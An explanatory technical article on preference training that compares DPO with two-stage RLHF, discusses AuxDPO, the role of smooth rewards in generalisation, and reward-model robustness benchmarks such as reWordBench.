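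Neither scarce data nor poor coverage can explain the failure, because the calculation uses the exact preference probabilities, the reference model gives every output a probability of one third, and the dataset includes every pair. The failure also doesn't depend on exact optimisation. The loss is convex in t and decreases as t rises from 0, so stopping early gives a smaller positive t, which still lowers the reward, but by less. This differs from the displacement that individual gradient steps can cause, because here the reward is lower even at the minimum of the loss.

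The choice of β affects how the policy goes wrong. The comparisons fix the product βt, so a smaller β means a larger t. With 50 middle–worst comparisons and five of each other kind, βt is 0.40. At β = 0.1, a common setting, t is therefore 4, and the policy produces the middle output 98% of the time and the best one 0.03% of the time. The average reward is 1.98, only slightly lower than before training. But at the same β, the best policy in this class would produce the best output almost every time, for an average of nearly 3. Checking only whether training lowered the average reward would miss most of this shortfall.

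A developer can't easily predict this because the threshold of 3.65 follows from the true rewards, which nobody observes. Such failures are also hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data, according to the summary of a talk by Gopalan (2025), *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*.

### Why a separate reward model can help

Two-stage RLHF fits the reward with its own parameters, so a limited policy doesn't have to distort the reward. Suppose the reward model learns the three rewards exactly. The second stage then selects the t with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty. As in the ideal case, the selected policy's average reward can't be lower than the reference model's, which is 2 here. This guarantee holds at any β and for any policy class that contains the reference model. It requires an accurate reward and a second stage that finds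 the optimum, or at least a policy that scores no worse on the objective than the reference model. PPO isn't guaranteed to find either.

Gopalan and colleagues also work out the direction in which RLHF moves. Near the reference model, the optimal parameters are approximately

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{\dagger} g,$$

where θ₀ are the reference model's parameters and g is the gradient of the average reward. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output distribution changes with the parameters, and F† is its inverse, or pseudo-inverse if it has none. In the example, g = −1/3 and F = 2/3, so t ≈ −1/(2β). This is negative, as it should be.

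This happens because a small change in t moves probability only between the middle and best outputs. The worst output's probability stays at one third to first order, so its reward does not affect which way t should move. RLHF in effect uses only the reward gap between the middle and best outputs. DPO must also fit the comparisons that involve the worst output, and if most of those pair it with the middle output, they push t the wrong way.

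The formula replaces the average reward with a straight line and the KL penalty with a parabola. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the errors become negligible when β is large enough, because the policy then stays close to the reference model. The proof requires log-probabilities to vary smoothly with the parameters, but it doesn't require similar outputs to have similar rewards. At β = 10, the formula gives t = −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.50, half the exact value of about −1.00.

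### Adding variables to correct the projection

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, keeps the single training stage but adds an adjustable number δ to each output's implicit reward. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big),$$

where m is the usual implicit margin. If δ could take any value, it could explain all the labels by itself and the policy would have no reason to change. AuxDPO therefore requires that

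$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0,$$

with an average over prompts if there are several. This condition allows only corrections that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged in the local approximation.

In the example, this means the middle and best outputs must have the same δ. Setting δ to 1.5 for both and to 0 for the worst output, with βt = −0.5, gives adjusted rewards of 1 for the middle output, 2 for the best and 0 for the worst. Only differences between rewards matter, and these match all three true gaps. The comparison counts affected the policy by determining how the error was spread across the gaps. With no error left, the policy no longer depends on them.

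The synthetic experiment confirms this. The table gives t, with the average reward in brackets. The last row uses β = 1. IPO is the related loss by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and DPOP is a variant of DPO that encourages a higher likelihood for chosen outputs.

| Method | 50 middle–worst comparisons, 5 of each other kind | 10 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 (1.90) | −0.43 (2.17) |
| IPO | 0.10 (1.97) | −0.10 (2.03) |
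| DPOP | 0.10 (1.97) | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 (2.20) | −0.50 (2.20) |
| Exact RLHF optimum | −1.00 (2.42) | −1.00 (2.42) |

AuxDPO reaches the locally approximated RLHF solution, which at this β still leaves about half of the possible gain unclaimed.

Gopalan and colleagues tested three language models on RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained the models on either 80% of the same benchmark or UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change in ranking accuracy relative to the starting model, with DPO before the slash and AuxDPO after it.

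| Model | Benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

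AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat both for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. The gains also appeared in the models' own generated answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning. Training on UltraFeedback raised its score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

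In a further test, they trained only part of each model. AuxDPO's advantage was clearest when they trained very little of it, such as the last layer alone, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem. But on most of the GPUs, training the 8-billion-parameter model reserved 81 GiB of memory with AuxDPO, compared with 26 GiB with DPO.

These results show that AuxDPO can improve on DPO, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by correcting the projection. The experiments have no RLHF baseline, so they can't show whether AuxDPO moved towards the RLHF solution. The theory also deals with a setting where possible outputs far outnumber parameters, which leaves many corrections that satisfy the condition on δ. When a large model is trained, its parameters far outnumber the outputs in the dataset. Unless the gradients of those outputs happen to be linearly dependent, only δ = 0 satisfies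 the condition exactly, and that gives back plain DPO. The implementation for large models enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and is designed to keep δ away from zero. The extra variables may therefore help for some other reason, for example by reducing how strongly individual labels affect the model.

Because of the same mismatch, the counterexample applies less directly to DPO. A model with billions of parameters can probably fit the labels of 60,000 pairs, so its limits may not show up on the training pairs. They matter for the much larger set of outputs that nobody compared.

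### When the reward model is limited too

The argument for RLHF assumed that the reward model learns the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the methods under different combinations of limits. The table compares policies by average true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

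| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the ideal optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Either can be better |

The two middle rows follow from what each method optimises. When RLHF has the true reward, it finds the best policy in the class by definition, so DPO can at most equal it. The three-output example is an instance of this case. When the policy is unrestricted, DPO reaches the ideal optimum, while RLHF may optimise a distorted reward. Neither ranking is guaranteed without exact optimisation, since a badly tuned PPO run can do worse than DPO even with a perfect reward model.

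When the reward model and the policy are both limited, the outcome depends on how they are limited. Suppose the reward model in the example can only give the middle, best and worst outputs scores of a, −a and 0. These are exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can represent, so fitting the reward model is the same problem as DPO. With the unbalanced data, the reward model learns a = 0.40, and at β = 1 the optimal policy for that reward has t = 0.40. RLHF then fails in exactly the same way as DPO. Splitting the training into two stages is not enough to prevent this failure, because the reward model must also be able to express more than the policy can.

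Shi and colleagues find that online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, can beat both methods in this matched case. In the example, the policy starts at t = 0 and produces all three outputs equally often, so all comparisons are equally common and t becomes negative. The best output then appears in more of the pairs, which lowers t further. With unlimited labels in each round and β = 1, t settles at about −0.87 and the average reward is 2.36. DPO on a fixed collection with equal counts stops at 2.17, as would RLHF with the matched reward model. Online DPO does better with the same policy class because its errors are on pairs that matter less to what the policy produces.

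Limited data can separate the methods even when both could express the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of many features, and RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to learn an effective reward. One reason a policy can be harder to learn than a reward is that it writes one token at a time. For an output of two tokens, a and b, the optimal probability of the first is

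$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{Z}\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid a)\, e^{r(a,b)/\beta}.$$

The sum runs over every possible continuation, so π*(a) can depend on many features even if r depends on few. A reward model scores the finished output, so it needs only the features that r depends on. This shows that RLHF can have a statistical advantage, but not how large that advantage is for real language models, whose rewards may not be sparse in this sense. Minimising the DPO loss more carefully wouldn't remove DPO's disadvantage, which comes from a shortage of labels.

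## What is a smooth reward, and which arguments need one?

A preference dataset covers a tiny share of the outputs a model could produce, so training is useful only if its effects extend to outputs that nobody compared. The usual reason to expect this is that the reward is smooth, meaning that similar outputs have similar rewards. For example, if raters prefer one reply to another, they should also prefer a slightly reworded version of the first to a slightly reworded version of the second. Smoothness supports one step of the inference from a reward gap to a better model, and the other steps need separate support.

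### A limit on how fast the reward can change

Take a single prompt and let d(y₁, y₂) be some measure of the distance between two outputs. A reward r is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of outputs,

$$|r(y_1)-r(y_2)| \le L\, d(y_1,y_2).$$

With L = 2, two outputs at a distance of 0.01 can differ in reward by at most 0.02. A Hölder reward meets a looser condition, in which outputs at a distance d can differ in reward by at most L d^α, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the two conditions are the same, and a smaller α lets the reward change faster over short distances. With L = 2 and α = 0.5, the same two outputs could differ by up to 0.2. A sharp reward is one that can change greatly between nearby outputs.

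Both conditions only limit how much rewards can differ, so outputs that are far apart may still have equal rewards. If the model can produce only finitely many outputs, and no two are at distance zero, every reward is Lipschitz for a large enough L. So calling a reward smooth means little without specifying L and how distance is measured.

Two invented pairs of texts show how much a reward's smoothness depends on the distance measure. The measures here are edit distance, counted in characters, and the distance between a language model's embeddings of the two texts.

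| Pair | Reward gap | Edit distance | Smallest possible L | Embedding distance | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 10 mg" and "Take 100 mg" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Two wordings of the same advice | 0.1 | 40 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 2 |

A Lipschitz constant must hold for all pairs, so the dosage pair determines it under both distances. With edit distance, L = 3 would allow two replies 40 characters apart to differ in reward by 120, so the bound rules out nothing. The problem with embedding distance is that it places the dangerous change as close as the harmless one.

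The constant L also depends on the units of embedding distance. Doubling every distance halves L without changing the reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) fixes the units by assuming that every coordinate of the embedding lies between 0 and 1.

A third choice is latent distance, measured after compressing each embedding to a few numbers. If the compression maps two outputs to the same point, a reward that is Lipschitz in latent distance must score them equally, even if the compression discarded the dose.

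### Two other meanings of "smooth"

Papers on preference training also describe losses as smooth, meaning that a small change in the model changes the loss only a little. The DPO loss is smooth in this sense as a function of the implicit margin, because its slope is always between −1 and 0, however sharp the true reward is. Rho proves that MADPO, which reweights the DPO loss by learned reward gaps, has bounded gradients. Bounded gradients help keep training stable, but they are unrelated to whether similar texts deserve similar scores.

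*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a squared preference loss has a similar property as a function of the policy's probabilities. The proof assumes that every output has a probability of at least some p_min, and the Lipschitz constant contains the factor 1/p_min. For a reply with a log-probability of −247, like those in the GPT-2 run described earlier, that factor is at least 10^107. The loss would still be Lipschitz, but the bound would be too large to be useful for replies of that length.

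Softened labels, such as the fractional labels described earlier, limit how far training pushes the margin on each pair, but they don't change how smooth the reward is.

### The argument in four premises

With a smooth reward, the case for expecting preference training to improve a model runs as follows.

1. Labels follow the reward gap, so the chosen output usually has the higher true reward.
2. Nearby outputs have similar rewards, so outputs near the chosen one are usually better than outputs near the rejected one.
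3. Training moves nearby outputs together, and "nearby" means the same thing here as it does for the reward.
4. The probability that the chosen output and its neighbours gain does not come from better outputs.

The conclusion is that the policy's average true reward rises.

Only the second premise is about smoothness. The fourth is very close to the conclusion, because moving probability δ from output a to output b changes the average reward by δ(r(b) − r(a)). If every such move is to an output with at least as high a reward, the average can't fall, whether or not the reward is smooth. The first three premises give a reason to believe that the moves are to such outputs.

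### When no single reward fits the labels

The first premise assumes that a true reward exists. When preferences form a cycle, the fitted rewards depend on how often the dataset compares each pair. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are equal. If C rarely appears, the comparisons between A and B determine the fit almost entirely, and A's fitted reward is about 1.4 higher than B's.

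*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever Bradley–Terry can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution the compared outputs come from. The fitted reward could therefore be smooth on one dataset and sharp on another, even if the raters and their opinions are the same.

### How far one comparison reaches

Suppose a true reward exists and is Lipschitz. We can then derive from the definition how far one comparison extends. The short derivation here is an illustration, not a published theorem.

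Let the chosen output's reward exceed the rejected one's by D. Take any output y′ within a distance ρ of the chosen output, and any y″ within ρ of the rejected one. The reward of y′ is at least r(y_w) − Lρ, and the reward of y″ is at most r(y_l) + Lρ. Subtracting gives

$$r(y') - r(y'') \ge D - 2L\rho,$$

which is positive whenever

$$\rho < \frac{D}{2L}.$$

With L = 2 and D = 1, the radius is 0.25. Every output less than 0.25 from the chosen one has a higher reward than every output less than 0.25 from the rejected one. At exactly 0.25 they could tie, because the reward could be 0.5 lower than the chosen output's on one side and 0.5 higher than the rejected output's on the other. For a Hölder reward, the radius is (D/(2L))^(1/α). With the same L and D and α = 0.5, that is only 0.0625.

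So one comparison can settle the order of many pairs that no rater saw. But the same inequality also limits D, because two outputs at a distance d can't differ in reward by more than Ld. The radius is therefore at most half the distance between the two compared outputs.

| Distance between the compared outputs | Largest possible reward gap (L = 2) | Probability that a rater prefers the better output, at that gap | Largest possible radius |
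|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.75 |

If the reward is smooth and two outputs are 0.05 apart, the label is nearly a coin toss. Comparing such similar outputs is therefore almost useless, and comparing dissimilar ones is more informative. If raters instead agree about two outputs that close, say 95% of the time, then the reward gap is about 3 and L is at least about 60.

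Whether the radius is large enough also depends on the size of the space. Suppose outputs were spread evenly over a 16-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A ball of radius 0.25 fills about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the cube. A dataset of 60,000 pairs gives 120,000 such balls, which together cover at most 0.0007% of it. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but they don't spread evenly, and the outputs a model is likely to produce for one prompt probably occupy a much smaller region. Still, a Lipschitz condition with a moderate constant leaves most of a high-dimensional space undecided unless we know something else about the reward.

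### When full comparison makes smoothness unnecessary

A reward can be arbitrarily sharp if raters compare every pair of outputs. Take the earlier example of three outputs with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the worst and the best are 0.01 apart. The constant L must then be at least 200, and comparing the worst output with the middle one would settle the order only within a radius of 0.0025. But with unlimited labels on all three pairs and an unrestricted policy, DPO still reaches the same optimum as before.

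People come close to full comparison when they rank language models instead of replies. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The organisers can estimate a separate score for each model without assuming that similar models have similar scores. In preference datasets for training, each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as replies. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each reply, which takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons for n replies. New replies would have no score, because they haven't been compared with anything.

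A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the reply's embedding, so labels on one reply also affect the scores of others. Sun and colleagues prove that the reward gaps predicted by a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on known embeddings converge to the true gaps over most of the embedding space as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding and that training gets close to the best fit.

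Their error bound for a reward gap grows without limit as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. That advice is for measuring the size of a gap, and close pairs are still bad for finding out which output is better.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, work out how the data requirement depends on smoothness. They consider a decision-maker who picks, for each prompt, the response with the highest learned reward. The regret is the true reward lost by not picking the best response, averaged over prompts. Apart from constants, and with N comparisons, their bound on the regret shrinks as

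$$N^{-\frac{s}{(d+2s)(3-2\kappa)}}.$$

Here d is the number of input dimensions and s is the order of smoothness. An order above 1 means that the reward's derivatives also change gradually. The coefficient κ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the best response nearly ties with another less often. If κ is 0.5, the share of prompts where raters' preference for the best response is within t of an even split is at most proportional to t. If κ is 0.9, that share is at most proportional to t⁹, so near-ties are very rare.

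The table gives the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the bound when d = 16.

| Smoothness | Near-ties almost absent (κ near 1) | No limit on near-ties (κ near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | about 262,000 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| s = 16 | 8 | 512 |

A Lipschitz reward corresponds roughly to s = 1, which makes learning too slow to be practical by this measure. But these are upper bounds for the worst-case reward of each kind, and actual reward models evidently learn from far less data. They probably succeed because the reward has more structure than a Lipschitz condition provides, such as depending on only a few directions in the embedding.

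Luo and colleagues assume that the reward is smooth in the prompt, meaning that similar prompts give similar rewards for any fixed response. They place no such limit on how the reward differs between two responses to the same prompt, which lets them also assume that near-ties are rare. If they also required smoothness across responses, any response very close to the best one would nearly tie with it, so a large set of paraphrases would violate the assumption that near-ties are rare.

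Both results are about the learned reward. They support the second premise but don't show how DPO changes a policy's probabilities.

### Making new pairs from old ones

If a preference label also holds for nearby pairs, one can generate those pairs and train on them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, do this without generating new text. Their method, LENS, represents each reply by 4,096 numbers from the last layer of a language model. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces these to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, decodes them back into an embedding, and gives it the original reply's label. They then train a small reward model on both the original and synthetic pairs.

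Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward gap of a synthetic pair is at least

$$D - 2L\,(L_g t + \epsilon)^{\alpha},$$

where D is the gap of the original pair, t bounds the size of the noise, L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the decoder, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. The expression in brackets is the distance a reply can move. For α = 1, the order is safe as long as that distance is below D/(2L), the radius derived above.

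They tested this by scoring pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons. The average gap between the two scores in a pair fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept the original order. They then expanded a set of 1,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness fourfold, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to choose the best of 16 replies. With Llama-3.1-8B, LENS raised the average score of the chosen replies, as measured by another reward model, from 1.43 to 1.96. Generating and labelling new text instead raised it from 1.49 to 1.78. LENS also reached a higher final score with each of the five other base models.

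The gains are evidence that nearby embeddings often share a preference order, but the theory behind them is weaker than it looks. The theorem assumes that the best reward model of a given kind is smooth, and a neural network with bounded weights is Lipschitz by construction, so its smoothness is no evidence about the raters' true reward. The 93.9% figure also comes from such a model. If the embedding put two different dosages close together, the synthetic pairs would contain the same error, and the test would probably not detect it.

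The theorem also requires the maximum reconstruction error, but Tao and colleagues report an average, about 0.83. If we treat that average as a distance and set α = 1, reconstruction error alone subtracts 1.66L from the guaranteed gap, and the order of an average pair is guaranteed only if L is below about 1.7.

A second theorem concerns how many original pairs one needs before synthetic ones help. Tao and colleagues put the threshold at about 66. With their estimated constants, the condition in the proof is

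$$0.366 \times N^{0.24} < 1.$$

The left-hand side grows with N, so the condition holds for fewer than 66 pairs and fails for more. The proof reverses the inequality when solving for N. With the 1,000 pairs used in the main experiments, the left-hand side is 1.92, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement. This doesn't contradict the measured gains, because the theorem only compares upper bounds on the error, but it means the theorem doesn't explain those gains as the paper says it does.

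### Does training use the same distance?

Even if nearby outputs have similar rewards, training might not move them together. The third premise can be stated in the same form as the second. Suppose the implicit reward, β times the log of an output's probability ratio, differs between two outputs by at most K times the distance between them. If DPO achieves a margin m on the compared pair, then by the calculation above, the margin stays positive when each output is replaced by a neighbour within m/(2K) of it.

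With m = 1 and K = 10, this radius is 0.05. A true reward with L = 2 and D = 1 preserves the raters' order out to 0.25, so the policy would be guaranteed to follow that order in only a small part of the region where it holds. A smaller K increases the radius but prevents the policy from learning sharp distinctions. For example, K would have to be at least 60 to match a reward gap of 3 between two dosages 0.05 apart.

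The two radii are comparable only if both use the same distance. If the true reward is smooth with respect to meaning and the policy is smooth with respect to some internal representation, the guarantee covers only outputs that are close in both.

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) derives the distance that training uses for the simple case where answers are single tokens and only the model's last layer changes. Training on one pair moves the margin of a new pair at a rate proportional to the overlap of their answers times the inner product of the model's embeddings of their prompts. The overlap is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token to the same other token, −2 if the preference is reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common.

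Suppose a model should answer "Yes" to a cautious statement and "No" to a reckless one, and the two statements differ by a single "not". If their embeddings are nearly the same, training on either statement's preference pair pushes the other's margin the wrong way. The nearby examples move together, as in the third premise, and this does harm because the correct answer changes sharply between them.

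For answers of several tokens, similar inner products appear at every position, along with terms that depend on the current probabilities. The result need not match any simple measure of textual similarity. For example, Razin and colleagues found that a score built from hidden embeddings predicted which pairs would lose probability, while edit distance did not.

#### Clusters instead of a smooth reward

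Im and Li's guarantee for new data doesn't mention a smooth reward. They assume that prompts form clusters, two for each of K concepts, such as statements that express risk aversion and statements that reject it. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred answer. The clusters for different concepts lie in perpendicular directions, apart from a component that all embeddings share. With Q training examples per cluster, they bound the share of new examples on which the margin has the wrong sign by

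$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

For a single concept, this expression drops below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion, so it gives no guarantee for any real dataset. It overstates the data requirement because it is a simplified form of a tighter bound in the appendix.

The data also fit the assumptions only in part. After Im and Li subtracted the shared component, Llama-2-7B's embeddings of statements about different personality traits and beliefs were nearly perpendicular, as the theory requires. But before subtraction, their average similarity was high, whereas the theorem's conditions limit the shared component to half the length of a concept's own direction, which implies a cosine similarity of at most 0.2.

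The theory's qualitative prediction was more accurate. When Im and Li fine-tuned the whole model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, margins on both training and test statements grew faster with fewer personas. This supports the claim about margins on unseen examples from the same distribution, but neither the theory nor the experiment addresses whether the preferred answers became more likely.

#### A Lipschitz rule for the policy

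In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) apply the Lipschitz condition to the policy's probabilities. They assume that if training drives a reply's probability to zero, any reply at a distance d from it has a probability of at most Ld. Rejecting one reply would then also limit the probability of nearby replies. They use this rule to choose which of a model's own replies to reject. They pick a few that are close to as many of the other replies as possible, with more weight on replies with a low reward.

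The rule is an assumption about training, and it barely constrains long text. If L = 1 and a reply lies 0.1 from a rejected one, the rule caps the reply's probability at 10%. Any particular reply of several hundred tokens is far less likely than that before training begins, so the cap doesn't require its probability to change.

The method also depends on a smooth reward, although it doesn't assume one. Suppressing a bad reply's neighbours helps only if they are bad too. The weights do little to protect good replies, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the lowest-reward reply counts at most 2.7 times as much as the highest-reward one. Gupta and colleagues exempt only the best reply from suppression.

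They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several selection methods, sampling 32 replies per prompt.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4% |
| SimPO with the best and worst replies | 47.6% |
| Reject the lowest-rated replies | 50.8% |
| Reject the lowest-rated reply in each cluster | 52.4% |
| Reject replies by the Lipschitz rule | 51.6% |

Gupta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the last method is optimal. But it came second, behind simple clustering and only 0.8 points ahead of a method that ignores distance. The results suggest that rejecting a varied set of replies helps, but they offer little support for the Lipschitz rule in particular.

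### A smooth reward with a worse result

The fourth premise can fail while the first two hold. The earlier invented example of "No over Never" gave the tokens Yes, No and Never the unembeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). Suppose the right answer is to disagree, politely if possible, so No has a reward of 1, Never 0.5 and Yes −1. This reward is Lipschitz with L = 1, meaning that any two tokens' rewards differ by at most the distance between their unembeddings. Raters who follow Bradley–Terry will usually prefer No to Never.

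A training step that moves the hidden embedding by (1, −1) changes the three scores by +1, −1 and −3. The exact new probabilities are below.

| Token | True reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 0.10 | 0.463 |
| No | 1 | 0.85 | 0.533 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Average reward | | 0.78 | 0.07 |

No was 17 times as likely as Never before the step and about 126 times as likely after it, so the step succeeded on that pair. But the probability of Yes rose by 0.363, nearly all of it taken from No, the best answer, and the average reward fell by 0.70. A smaller L would not have prevented this, because halving all three rewards would halve both L and the loss of average reward but leave every probability in the table the same.

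Smoothness doesn't guarantee that the chosen output's probability rises, even when training is perfect. If the three outputs with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the reward is a straight line with L = 1, about as smooth as a non-constant reward can be. Yet at β = 1, as shown earlier, the middle output loses a little probability at the optimum. The published work on smooth rewards described here contains no theorem that a smooth reward alone makes likelihood rise. Its results concern the accuracy of learned rewards, the order of synthetic pairs or the sign of the margin.

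*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) has the nearest result linking distance to probability, for actions described by continuous numbers. The score is the direction in which a small change to the action raises its log-probability fastest. If the learned score is within ε of the true one everywhere, the learned difference in log-probability between two actions is off by at most ε times the distance between them. For ε = 2 and actions 0.05 apart, the error is at most 0.1. The theorem assumes that the learned policy is already accurate, so it can't explain how training makes it accurate. It also controls only the difference between two log-probabilities, so both could fall together without affecting the bound. The result has no direct counterpart for text, because a token can't change by an arbitrarily small amount.

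## What happens when a small edit changes the reward sharply?

Researchers can check whether a reward is smooth by scoring pairs of similar outputs and seeing how much the scores differ. The result depends heavily on which pairs they choose.

### Image rewards change slowly as a picture forms

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It works on a latent, a compressed numerical version of the picture. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains such models with a reward for the predicted picture at each of 50 steps. To save time, the method runs the reward model at only three steps and estimates the other rewards from the similarity of the latents. This works only if the reward is smooth, meaning that similar latents get similar rewards.

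To test this, they generated pictures with SD-Turbo, a fast image model, and compared the predicted pictures from every pair of steps in the same run. Fifty steps give 1,225 pairs per run, so their 156,800 pairs correspond to 128 runs. For each pair, they divided the change in reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the distance between the latents. The table gives these ratios in thousandths.

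| Reward model | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.206 | 0.981 | 2.536 |
| ImageReward | 0.111 | 0.940 | 2.461 |
| HPSv2 | 0.155 | 0.725 | 2.483 |
| PickScore | 0.191 | 0.870 | 1.809 |

The maximum is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant L. Zhang and colleagues call the values consistently small and conclude that smoothness is a universal property of rewards in latent space. But whether a constant of 0.0025 is small depends on the typical distance between latents, which they don't give. If two latents are 1 apart, their rewards can differ by at most 0.0025, but if they are 400 apart, the difference can span the reward's whole range.

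Distances between latents can be large because latents have many coordinates. SD-Turbo's latent has 16,384 at its standard resolution. If two such latents had independent random coordinates with a variance of 1, they would be about 181 apart. At that distance, the largest constant in the table would allow the reward to change by up to 0.46.

The spread of the ratios is more informative than the constant because it doesn't depend on the units of distance. The median is about a tenth of the maximum or less, so most changes are far gentler than the worst one. That seems to be enough for estimating rewards along a run. In a test with the Aesthetic Score, training with three scored steps gave better results than scoring every step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise from scoring each step directly.

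The evidence is weak for other uses because all the pairs show the same picture at different stages, and none comes from a deliberate edit such as adding a sixth finger to a hand. The largest ratio in a sample is also only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, which may be much higher.

### Text reward models under edits that keep the meaning

Results for deliberate edits are much less reassuring. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher. The transformations should leave that order unchanged. Some put the text into a fixed template, some imitate typing errors or faulty speech recognition, and some target code, mathematics or safety. The paper tests ten of the highest-ranked reward models available in December 2024.

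The table shows ranking accuracy before and after some of the edits for two of these models. The 8-billion-parameter model scores each answer, while the 70-billion-parameter model takes both answers as input and picks one.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
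| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" after every line of the better program, "# good" after every line of the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| The other program appended, where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

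In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution has its final answer in a box and the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping these formats doesn't change the reasoning, so the drop in mathematics means that part of the original accuracy must have come from the format. When accuracy falls below 50% after an edit, the model gives the higher reward to the worse answer more often than to the better one.

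Replacing letters with lookalikes is the cleanest test, because a reader sees the same text. The distance between the two versions, measured by what a reader sees, is zero, so if their scores differ at all, the reward model is not Lipschitz in that distance for any constant.

Paraphrases are harder to interpret because another language model wrote them and may not have kept the meaning. If the worse answer was worse because of its style, rewriting both answers may also have removed the difference. Some edits raised accuracy. Appending a random Twitter handle took another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 80%. Among the seven models that output scores, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place on 18 of the 28 transformations.

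### What steadier scores cost

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For an answer y with a known score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimise

$$\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

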